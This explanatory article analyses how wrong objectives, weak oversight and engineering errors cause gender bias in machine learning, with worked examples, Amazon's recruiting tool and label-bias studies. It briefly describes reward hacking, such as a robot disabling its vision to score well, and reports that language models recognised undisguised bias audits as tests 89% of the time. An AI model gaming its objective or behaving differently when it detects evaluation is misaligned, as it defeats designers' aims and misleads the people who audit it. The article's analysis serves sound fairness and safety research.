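# How wrong objectives, weak oversight and engineering errors produce gender bias in machine learning

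## What is a gender-biased outcome, and how can a system produce one by accident?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Firms use it to filter job applications and lenders use it to assess borrowers, so its errors can deprive people of a job or a loan. An outcome is gender-biased when women and men fare differently under such a system and the difference is harmful and unjustified. This can happen without anyone intending it. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a disparity between groups does not show that the designer wanted one. They ask instead whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful, and say these questions rarely have simple answers. Statisticians use the word "bias" more narrowly, for an estimate whose average misses the true value,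 such as a delivery forecast that always comes out a few hours early.

### How a system learns from examples

The parts are easiest to see in a toy hiring problem that Barocas and colleagues work through. An employer has records of people it hired in the past. Each record holds two facts, the person's college grade average and interview score, and one answer, the average performance review after two years in the job. The records are the training data. The answer attached to each example is its label, and the label is what the system learns to predict. A very simple model would be:

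predicted review = *a* + *b* × grade average + *c* × interview score

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the model's weights, and they can start at any value. To improve them, the computer needs a score for how well the model is doing. The objective function provides that score, which training minimises or maximises. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes it as an expression that is large when the model performs poorly and small when it performs well. For the hiring model, it could be the squared difference between the real review and the predicted one, averaged over all past employees. Training adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* little by little until that average stops falling. In some systems the designer writes a reward instead, and training increases it.

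The employer can then predict a review for each new applicant and hire everyone above a cutoff. Neither the model nor the objective function includes gender or any other group. Yet the textbook's example divides applicants into two groups, drawn as triangles and squares, and the triangles are hired more often because squares received lower reviews in the past. Managers may have marked the squares unfairly, the workplace may have been hostile to them, or the difference may go back to their schooling, but the data cannot show why the reviews were lower.

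A review score is also only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how good an employee is. Customers' prejudices can affect sales figures too, even though these look more objective. Barocas and colleagues regard errors in the choice of label as especially serious because if the label differs from what the employer meant, the predictions will too.

Before using the model, developers test it on examples kept out of training, comparing its predictions with the known labels. Deployment comes next, when the system starts to handle real cases. Ideally, somebody keeps monitoring it.

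Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, follow the same pattern on a far greater scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers expose a large network to billions or trillions of examples, and for text the usual objective is to predict the next word. Post-training then refines the model for use. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. People cannot judge every output, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, on a limited number of human judgements and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. Rudner and Toner mention an early experiment of this kind, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human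 judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip.

### Three measures of gender bias

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. For a shortlist, the comparison is between P(shortlisted | woman), the probability that an applicant is shortlisted given that she is a woman, and P(shortlisted | man). An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the system is wrong about them. The system can wrongly reject a qualified applicant or accept an unqualified one, and it can have a gap in one type of error but not the other.

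These measures can disagree about the same set of decisions. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that a screening system produces these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 60 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants | 80 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
| Shortlisted among the qualified | 56 of 80 (70%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Shortlisted among the unqualified | 4 of 120 (3%) | 3 of 75 (4%) |

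By selection rate, the system looks bad for women. The four-fifths rule, a common American test, requires every group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and the women's rate of 20% is only two-thirds of the highest rate, 30%. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* traces the rule to federal guidelines of 1978. The rule may lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring had gone to the White House for review.

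The same system looks nearly unbiased by its error rates. It wrongly rejects 30% of qualified men and 32% of qualified women, and it wrongly accepts very few people of either sex.

Some algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members who make the shortlist, and *f* the share of its unqualified members who do. Then:

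selection rate = *t* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both sexes, the selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *q*. In the example, *t* is about 0.69, *f* is about 0.04 and the difference in *q* is 0.15, which gives about 0.10, the whole ten-point gap. With equal error rates, the gap closes only if the two groups have the same share of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the screening cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones.

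Barocas and colleagues criticise both selection rates and error rates. An employer can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women. The women it hires will then do worse on average, and their record will count against later female applicants. Comparing error rates guards against that, but error rates depend on the label. In the example, somebody decided that only 25 of the women were qualified. If that judgement came from biased reviews and another 15 women were good enough, then at most 20 of the 40 qualified women (50%) made the shortlist, against 70% of the men. The gap would grow from two points to at least twenty without any change to the system.

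An investigator can run the gender-swap test without knowing who is qualified. They change only the name, pronoun or other sign of gender in an input and compare the outputs. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers fictitious applications. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how otherwise identical CVs drew more call-backs with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones.

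Software makes the test easy to repeat thousands of times, though the results can depend heavily on how the investigator sets it up. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six language models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models leaned towards less stereotypically male names, but the preference varied greatly between sentences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a more controlled version, with 12 nameless profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. They put every profile under 40 different names and had five language models rate, approve or rank the results. They report contrasts by race, not gender, and none of the 36 planned contrasts remained significant after statistical correction. Place in the list mattered at least as much as the name. Candidates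 listed first gained 0.11 ranks, nearly twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, though the data could not firmly distinguish the two effects.

When asked an open question about the purpose of an undisguised comparison, the models also described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An even-handed result on such a test is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats real applicants.

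The swap test is also limited because it measures only the effect of the sign that was swapped. Barocas and colleagues note that the age at which people start programming is correlated with gender. If a screening system marks down late starters, changing Anna to Adam on a CV does not change the result, so the test shows no bias even though the system may shortlist far fewer women. The employer in the example could pass the swap test and still have its ten-point gap. Changing the name also does not remove every other sign of gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work on nine openly downloadable models in which the prose of CVs revealed demographic identity even though the CVs carried no identifying details.

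### Accidents and their three sources

Measuring a gap does not explain how a system produced it when nobody meant the system to be unfair. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provides a widely used vocabulary for unintended harm. It defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from" the poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. This definition excludes deliberate discrimination and disparities that harm nobody, so a gap in selection rates is not by itself an accident.

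The definition includes three sources: specifying the wrong objective function, not being careful about the learning process, and other implementation errors. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems they describe with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, but each source can also produce gender bias.

A specification error is an objective that differs from what the designer wanted, so a system that pursues it well still does harm. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. More practice does not help, because the objective does not include the vase. Rudner and Toner give an example from hiring. Amazon's experimental CV tool learned to favour people who resembled past hires, so it gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

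In an oversight failure, the designer may know what a good result is, or at least be able to recognise one, but lacks the resources to check closely very often. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the real aim is how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the cleaned office, but training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Harm goes unnoticed when people check the system against the real aim too rarely, or check the wrong things. A team might track how often its screening system agrees with recruiters overall but never split the figure by sex, and so fail to notice that the system rejects qualified women.

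Implementation mistakes, the most ordinary of the three causes, occur when code, data handling or settings do not do what the designer specified. For example, a script that matches applicants to their employment records by surname could omit years of experience from the files of women who changed their names when they married.

The original division is less tidy than these examples suggest. When Amodei and colleagues sort their research problems, they narrow the third category from implementation errors in general to systems that have the right objective but go wrong because the training data are insufficient or poorly curated, or because the model is too simple for the task. Skewed data therefore have no fixed place in the scheme. They reflect a fault in the objective if a designer chose past hiring decisions as the label, but a fault in the implementation if a faulty script deleted half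 the women's records. The resulting gap could look the same from outside, so identifying its source takes further tests and some knowledge of what the designer intended.

Amodei and colleagues did not include gender in their original scheme, and they mention discrimination only near the end, in a list of related problems that may overlap with accidents. *Mitigating Accidental Gender Inequalities in AI Systems* (Bayrak, 2024) applies their definition to gender. In its version, the accident is a gender-biased result, and the sources are a badly defined goal, inattention during learning and other implementation mistakes. The paper is a philosophical essay in an undergraduate journal, not an empirical study, and it takes its cases from other people's work. It mainly argues that fairness, understood through feminist philosophy, should take priority over accuracy as the goal of AI systems.

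The essay sorts its cases under headings from Amodei and colleagues, which are narrower than the three sources. One heading is "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. Some cases fit their headings poorly. For instance, Bayrak puts face recognition's higher error rates for women under reward hacking but attributes them to training sets that left people out, which is a fault in the data.

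## How can one tell which kind of failure caused a bias?

Specification errors, oversight failures and implementation mistakes need different repairs. More data will not correct a bad objective, and a better objective will not correct a bug. Three questions help to separate the causes:

- Would the bias remain if the system learned perfectly from unlimited data? If so, suspect the objective.
- Would more checks, or better ones, against the designer's real aim have stopped it? If so, oversight failed.
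- Does the system depart from its written specification? If so, somebody made an implementation mistake.

More than one kind of failure can contribute to the same bias. Suppose an employer trains a screening system to predict managers' ratings, the managers mark women down, and nobody compares the shortlist with other evidence of ability. The objective is then wrong and the oversight is weak. Amodei and colleagues expect this kind of overlap. Designers who can only rarely check the real aim will train on a stand-in that is easier to check, and the stand-in may omit harms that a thorough check would have penalised.

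### The unlimited-data test

Amodei and colleagues call an objective wrong when maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) use the same thought experiment in *Conscientious Classification*, a guide for data scientists. They argue that with unlimited data and enough computing power, a system would perfectly reproduce the process that generated its data. If that process discriminates against women, the system will too.

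Nobody has unlimited data, but it is possible to estimate what more data would do. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained systems on samples of growing size and fitted a curve to the error rate of each group:

error = *d* + *k* / *n*ʳ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *k* is the size of the avoidable error, and *r* is how fast that error shrinks as *n* grows. With enough data, the second term goes to zero and only *d* remains, so more data of the same kind cannot close the gap between the women's *d* and the men's *d*.

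They applied this to census records of 32,561 people, from which a system had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The system did not see anyone's gender. It missed about 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, so part of it came from a shortage of data. According to the fitted curves, a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The system also mistook low earners for high earners more often among men (11%) than among women (3%), and the curves suggest that about eight points of that gap would remain.

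In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a system predicted book ratings from the text of reviews and made larger errors when the book's author was a woman. They found that collecting more reviews of books by writers of the less represented gender might eliminate this gap.

The objective is not necessarily the cause of all the bias that remains. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the census system missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. One possible reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the recorded facts explain men's salaries better than women's in those jobs. If so, the remedy is to record finer job categories. A model too simple to fit both groups would also leave a gap, however much data it had. The condition of "perfect learning" rules out the simple model, but an investigator still has to check whether extra facts about each person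 would narrow the gap before concluding that the objective is at fault.

The estimate also misses prejudice in the labels, which Chen and colleagues set aside. Their error rates compare predictions with recorded incomes. If employers underpay women, a perfect predictor of income will predict the underpayment correctly and show no error-rate gap. An employer who used its predictions to set salaries would continue the underpayment. The unlimited-data test is useful only if one compares the result with what the designer wanted, in this case a fair salary, as well as with the label.

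### The checking test and the specification test

In hindsight, one can imagine a check that would have caught almost any harm, so it is too easy to answer yes when asking whether a check would have helped. The answer is informative when one can name a check the team could have run at the time and say what the team would have changed after seeing the result.

d'Alessandro and colleagues suggest several that cost little. Before training, a team can measure whether the labels already differ between women and men, list the input facts that correlate strongly with gender, and count how many women the data contain. After training, it can run the chosen measure of discrimination on the system's decisions. They call skipping such tests altogether the greatest error that a data scientist can make during evaluation. If a count of the women in the data would have taken an afternoon and nobody did it,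 oversight failed. If the only useful check would have been to hire everyone and wait two years, it is harder to blame the team for leaving it out, and the weakness of the proxy becomes the more important fact.

One can check whether a system follows its specification only if the written specification is precise enough to violate. "Find the best candidates" is too vague, because almost any program could be said to follow it. A usable specification states which records to train on, what the label is, and which facts to withhold from the system. If it requires the programmers to remove gender and they leave in a column with "Mr" and "Mrs", they have made an implementation mistake. But if it calls for training on ten years of job applications and they do exactly that, the implementation is correct, even though the result may be very unfair to women. Without a written specification, staff and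 outsiders can only argue about what everybody meant.

### Where do biased data belong?

People often explain a case of gender bias by saying that the data were biased. This does not settle which failure occurred, since skewed data have no fixed place in the scheme of Amodei and colleagues. Their paper lists the causes twice, in its introduction and in section 2:

| Introduction | Section 2 |
|---|---|
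| The designer specifies the wrong objective | The designer specifies the wrong objective |
| The designer is not careful about the learning process | The designer could recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is too expensive |
| The designer commits other implementation errors | The objective is right, but the data are insufficient or poorly curated, or the model is too weak |

The rows after the first don't really match. Section 2 lists poor data and weak models last, but the paper's abstract describes the same group of problems as undesirable behaviour during the learning process, which sounds more like the introduction's middle entry. Only the introduction clearly includes ordinary bugs, while the cost of checking appears clearly only in section 2. Together, the lists contain four causes: a wrong objective, too little checking, poor data or models, and bugs.

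The unlimited-data test distinguishes two problems that people call biased data. Suppose the labels are performance reviews written by managers who were prejudiced against women. A million more reviews from the same managers would only teach the system to reproduce their prejudice more exactly. This is a specification error, because the designer wanted the system to predict ability but gave it managers' opinions as the target.

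Now suppose the reviews are fair but few of them concern women. According to d'Alessandro and colleagues, a learning algorithm that has seen few members of a group tends to fall back on average trends, which mostly come from the larger group, so it may never learn what distinguishes a good candidate in the smaller one. More examples of women would help. The target is right, and the failure is in learning. This failure is also an implementation mistake only if the specification called for more women's records than the system received.

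"Unlimited data" has to include the people the system will serve. If a sampling method excludes women, collecting more data the same way won't add any women, and the system will still learn nothing about them.

Not everyone would classify prejudiced labels this way. d'Alessandro and colleagues divide the causes of discrimination into misspecification, data issues and process failures such as neglecting to audit. They count a subjective or badly chosen target as misspecification but put data that record past prejudice under data issues. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) attributes noise in the labels, which it says is commonly called label bias, to data collection rather than the learning process. That is at least consistent with treating such labels and a shortage of examples as separate problems.

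The case for calling biased labels a wrong target is mainly practical, since calling them a data problem invites people to gather more data. In another example from d'Alessandro and colleagues, which they classify as a sampling problem, managers who distrust a group may watch its members more closely and so record more lateness, even if everyone is late equally often. If managers watch women in this way, collecting more of their records will not help. The employer needs a different label, such as arrival times from a door lock that records everyone in the same way.

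The distinction can be hard to prove. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* notes that researchers usually lack the best possible predictor for a task, so they often cannot estimate label noise directly. An investigator needs evidence from outside the reviews to show that the reviews are prejudiced.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the best-known case of gender bias in hiring software. Most accounts of it are based on a single Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

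Amazon began to build the programs in 2014. It created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. Amazon trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's". It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

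Staff edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms they had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still find other ways to sort candidates unfairly. Fortune (2018) went further, reporting that the team had decided it was impossible to prevent this. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Whether unlimited data would have removed the bias depends on the label, which Dastin never specifies in the Reuters report. Later writers tend to supply one. Rudner and Toner, for instance, describe a tool that favoured people who resembled past hires, but Dastin mentions only résumés that people submitted. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, offers a similar reading in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. In her account, the tool looked for résumés like those in its training set, which virtually guarantees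 a copy of the existing workforce.

If the tool was trained to predict past hiring decisions, or if it scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones, the target was wrong and more of the same data would not have helped. If it was trained to predict a fair measure of later performance, the bias could have come from having too few women in the data, and adding more women's résumés might have fixed it.

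The words the tool penalised give some reason to suspect the target. If the labels are fair, a model will usually give a word that is merely rare little weight in either direction. A few words out of 50,000 will get the wrong weight by chance, but these errors favoured men: "women's" and the names of women's colleges lost points, while verbs typical of men gained them. A target that favoured men would produce this pattern. It would also explain why the team had so little faith in its edits, since the models could still learn the same preference from other words. This inference rests on a news report, though, and a record of the label would be much better evidence.

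Amazon's oversight was better than its reputation suggests, since staff noticed the problem within about a year and eventually gave up the project. But before then, according to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when they searched for new hires, though they never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon stated that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both statements can be true if looking at the recommendations does not count as evaluating candidates. But a recruiter who starts from the top of a list may never reach the women the tool placed at the bottom. Comparing ratings by sex before any recruiter saw them would have prevented that, so the answer to the checking question is a partial yes.

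Dastin does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool. Amodei and colleagues count a failure as an accident only if it causes harm, so Amazon's case may have been a near miss.

There are also signs of an implementation mistake. Because of problems with the underlying data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and produced almost random results, which no designer would specify. The report does not describe the specification, and without it we cannot tell whether a programmer mishandled the records or the records were poor to begin with.

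A screening tool whose results are so close to random that it cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones will still reject more women if it deducts points for the word "women's". Amazon may even have considered its tool's poor results a worse failure than the bias, since the sources link the shutdown to both.

### Bayrak's sorting of the cases

Bayrak classifies the Amazon tool as a case of negative side effects. In the work of Amodei and colleagues, a side effect is damage to something that the objective ignores, such as a vase in a robot's way. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase. Amazon's tool, by contrast, used the word "women's" to calculate its ratings. The unfairness was therefore in the ranking that the designers had asked for, rather than in damage done while producing it.

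Bayrak may still have identified the right kind of failure, since side effects also come from a wrong objective, even if the heading fits badly. Amodei and colleagues say that designers often write "perform task X" when they should have added common-sense constraints, and fairness to women could be one of these. But the essay attributes the bias to training résumés that came mostly from men and reflected past hiring. This leaves open whether the target was wrong or too few of the résumés came from women, a distinction the classification should make clear.

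The essay's credit example has the same weakness. It describes algorithms that offer men better loans than women with identical finances and attributes this to historical bias in the data, but it names no lender or label, so none of the three questions can be answered.

The heading "reward hacking" fits face and voice recognition even less well. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can score highly by disabling its vision, but a face-recognition system scores worse on its own objective each time it makes an error on a woman's face. If the errors come from a shortage of women's faces in the training set, as the essay suggests, adding more of them should reduce the errors, so this is a failure of learning.

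Bayrak attributes gender bias in speech recognition to an inability to process higher-pitched voices. That inability could come from too few recordings of women or from a badly designed component, and each would need a different fix. Amodei and colleagues discuss a similar problem under distributional shift, their term for using a system on inputs unlike its training data. A speech system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

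The same part of the essay criticises companies for giving digital assistants female voices, which may reinforce the idea that women are there to serve. This could well be harmful, but it doesn't require a learning process, because somebody picked the voice. Bayrak calls the choice intentional.

One of the essay's examples comes close to reward hacking, but the unlimited-data test again points to a failure of learning rather than of the objective. A program trained on photographs in which mostly women cooked labelled men in kitchens as women. Answering "woman" whenever a kitchen appears is an easy way to score well on such photographs. But the labels were presumably correct, and a perfect learner would have looked at the person.

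Bayrak lists biased training data a third time under safe exploration. In Amodei and colleagues, safe exploration concerns systems that try risky actions while they learn, such as a robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The mix-up probably comes from section 2 of their paper, where one paragraph introduces both poor data and safe exploration. Because biased data appear under all three of Bayrak's headings, the headings do not help a reader decide what to repair.

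Bayrak places no case under scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues' heading for aims that are impractical to check often. Bayrak lists "oversight in the learning process" among the sources of accidents, but seems to mean a lapse of attention, whereas Amodei and colleagues mean supervision. This confusion leaves the essay without the one category that concerns checking.

### Does "accident" assume a well-meaning designer?

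A more basic objection is that sorting failures this way starts from the designer's intentions. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the scheme with real failures and found it too narrow. None of their cases concerns gender, but the argument also applies to gender bias.

They first object to what they call an "assumption of benevolent designer intent". People who control a system can choose its priorities, sometimes knowing that these will hurt others with less influence. Calling the result a side effect suggests that nobody foresaw it. They also think that AI safety research neglects ordinary engineering, from writing the specification to maintaining the finished product, although safety problems are often most visible there.

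Their most telling example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. American investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and traced the company's contributing failures to its "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, which differs from the failure Amodei and colleagues describe, where oversight fails because checking takes too many resources.

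*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for its language about users who do not intend harm. The paper argues that once a type of malfunction is known, developers can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, writes about far larger dangers, including human extinction, but also holds that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better.

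The best reply is that "accident" describes what the designer intended, not whether anyone is to blame. In the comments on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that the official commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Krueger accepted that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in the paper by Amodei and colleagues, but insisted that a known side effect is not an accident.

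That last condition is worth adopting because it divides the Amazon case by date. The bias the models picked up before anyone noticed can count as an accident, but any influence they had on recruiters after 2015 was a risk the company knew about.

The complaint about engineering is partly right. The original paper's introduction includes implementation errors in the definition, but none of its five research problems is about ordinary bugs or careless management. Asking whether a system departs from its specification takes those bugs into account. Asking which checks a team could have run, and why it did not run them, would have exposed the neglect at Uber.

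The complaint about power is harder to answer, because the standard in all three questions is the designer's aim. Suppose an employer wants staff who will never take parental leave and trains a system to find them. The system turns away women who could do the job, and this bias would remain even with unlimited data. But the objective is exactly what the employer wanted, every check against that aim succeeds, and the code follows the specification, so there is nothing to repair by the standard of the three questions.

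Adding to the three questions seems more sensible than replacing them, since they still help find faults that a well-meaning employer would want to repair. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* recommends a similar approach to AI risks in general, keeping the categories of accident and misuse and adding a structural perspective on the conditions that shape how people build and use the technology. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat organisational failure as a separate path to harm, while still drawing on Amodei and colleagues for the technical ones. For hiring, the extra question would be who chose the aim and whether the people it affects had any say in it. Raji and Dobbe want those people to have meaningful ways to object, and applicants could do so most effectively before anyone has decided what a good employee is.

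## How can an objective that never mentions gender lead to gender bias?

A system trained to make as few mistakes as possible can still treat women worse than men, even if gender appears in neither its objective nor its data. The label may already put women at a disadvantage, errors on women may barely affect the average, or the most common answer may be the safest guess when the evidence is unclear.

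A poorly chosen label is a fairly obvious specification error. Averages and safe guesses are harder to spot as causes of gender bias, because few designers would object to minimizing mistakes.

### Predicting a proxy

The classic study of a bad proxy concerns race, not gender. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program did not receive patients' race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

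The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had poorer access to care and less reason to trust it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that closing this gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

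Past hiring decisions and managers' ratings can fail as labels in the same way. Suppose that each recorded score combines a person's real quality with an advantage or penalty that depends on gender:

recorded score = real quality + group advantage, or *Y′* = *Y* + *B*

A system trained on *Y′* will learn *B* to the extent that it can tell men from women. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much of the prejudice gets through. Their measure is the average gap between the male and female versions of an application on a gender-swap test:

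gap = gap with fair labels + (*B*ₘ − *B*f) × (*π*ₘ − *π*f)

Here *B*ₘ and *B*f are the average advantages of men and women in the labels. *π*ₘ is the probability, given the information the model receives, that the male version of an application comes from a man, and *π*f is the same probability for the female version. If the information reveals nothing about gender, the two probabilities are equal and the last term is zero. If it makes gender obvious, their difference is close to 1 and the model learns nearly all the prejudice.

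Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and then added a prejudice of known size, raising men's scores by *b* points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. The models received the text of each application but no gender field. The text gave gender away almost completely, with a difference of 0.91 between the two probabilities, so the formula became:

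gap = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91

With *b* at 1, that is about 1.2 points in men's favour. With *b* at 2.5, it is about 3.9 points, which is a lot when most applicants score between 10 and 17. At the higher level of prejudice, if the programme had admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, the share of women would have fallen to almost zero. The average real score of the admitted class would also have fallen, because weaker men would have displaced stronger women.

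### Why deleting the gender field does not help

Isley and colleagues also removed signs of gender from the applications, including names, pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and words such as "daughter". A model could still often predict an applicant's gender from the remaining text. Given one man and one woman chosen at random, it rated the man as more likely to be male about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99.6% for a model using the original text.

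A model trained on text with the gender words redacted automatically passes a gender-swap test, because redaction makes both versions of an application identical. It can still learn the prejudice in the labels through the remaining clues to gender. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a credit system approves an applicant under a rule that does not mention gender but applies only to men.

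In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of prejudiced labels with those of a shortage of women in the data. They corrupted training data in controlled ways and tested the resulting systems on unaltered data. One system identified high earners in census records, and another detected disease in chest X-rays. The table shows the percentage-point gap between men and women in the share of real cases that each system found.

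| Change to the training data | Census incomes | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Remove 80% of women | 9 | 3 |
| Remove all women | 21 | 6 |
| Mislabel 20% of women's positive cases | 21 | 9 |
| Mislabel 80% of women's positive cases | 52 | 40 |

On the census data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman from the training set. Adding more women to a dataset with prejudiced labels may therefore achieve little.

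Both datasets contained strong signs of gender. Mislabelling did less harm where the remaining facts revealed less about a person's group, as in two of the datasets on race. Ceccon and colleagues also weakened the effect of mislabelling on the census system by removing the facts most closely correlated with gender, though some of those facts may also be useful for the task.

### Better labels and better inputs

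The most direct remedy is to change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three versions of the health program that differed only in what they predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the Black share was 14.1% when the program predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

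The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure. Doctors who reviewed the program's suggestions had corrected only a small part of the bias.

A better label can make a system worse at its old task. The patients ranked highest by the version trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the version trained on cost, which matters to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that producing new labels takes deep knowledge of the field and repeated experiments. Hiring poses a further obstacle because employers usually see how well people perform only if they hire them.

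When no better label is available, Isley and colleagues suggest limiting the information given to the model. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to write 396 criteria on coursework, grades, work experience and other matters, then had language models score every application against them. These scores revealed little about gender. A model trained on them showed almost no gap on the swap test, even when the labels were heavily biased. It also admitted the most gender-balanced class of any method they compared, and the one with the highest real scores.

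The models given the full text were better at predicting the prejudiced scores but worse at predicting the real ones. An employer who chose the model that best matched past decisions would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

Drawing up the criteria for this remedy took a lot of expert time, and the evidence comes from a single programme with an artificial prejudice. A list of legitimate criteria also doesn't guarantee that the model weights each one fairly. If women do more public service, labels biased against women can teach a model to undervalue public service. Isley and colleagues simulated a similar problem by favouring graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The model still passed the swap test, but the quality of the admitted class declined as the favouritism grew. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports that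 a similar method reduces the gender bias that language models pick up from preference judgements.

Two other remedies did worse in the admissions experiment. The first mathematically removed information about gender from the model's inputs. This pushes women's and men's selection rates together even when one group is better qualified, and it produced a weaker class than the 396 criteria did. The second averaged the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which reduced the number of women admitted. With fair labels, the full-text model had slightly favoured women, apparently because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the model could not extract from the text. Averaging removed this advantage even though the women's qualifications justified it.

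The same effect could also explain the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool. Isley and colleagues point out that a model may penalise the word "women's" even if its labels are fair, because its inputs lack some job-relevant fact correlated with gender. So the penalised words are weaker evidence of a bad target than they seem. If missing facts were the cause, a new label would not have been enough, and Amazon would have needed more information about applicants.

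### How an average can hide errors on women

Even with fair labels and useful inputs, the usual objective adds up the errors on everyone and divides by the number of people. For two groups this gives:

average error = share of men × error on men + share of women × error on women

or *E* = *p*ₘ*e*ₘ + *p*f*e*f. Suppose that 90% of the people in the data are men, and that the designer can choose between two models. For every 1,000 people, they make these errors:

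| | 900 men | 100 women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 (2%) | 20 (20%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| Model B | 36 (4%) | 4 (4%) | 40 (4.0%) |

Training to minimise average error selects model A, which is wrong about women ten times as often as about men. The objective weights every person equally, but there are so few women in the training data that a small improvement in accuracy for men outweighs a large drop for women.

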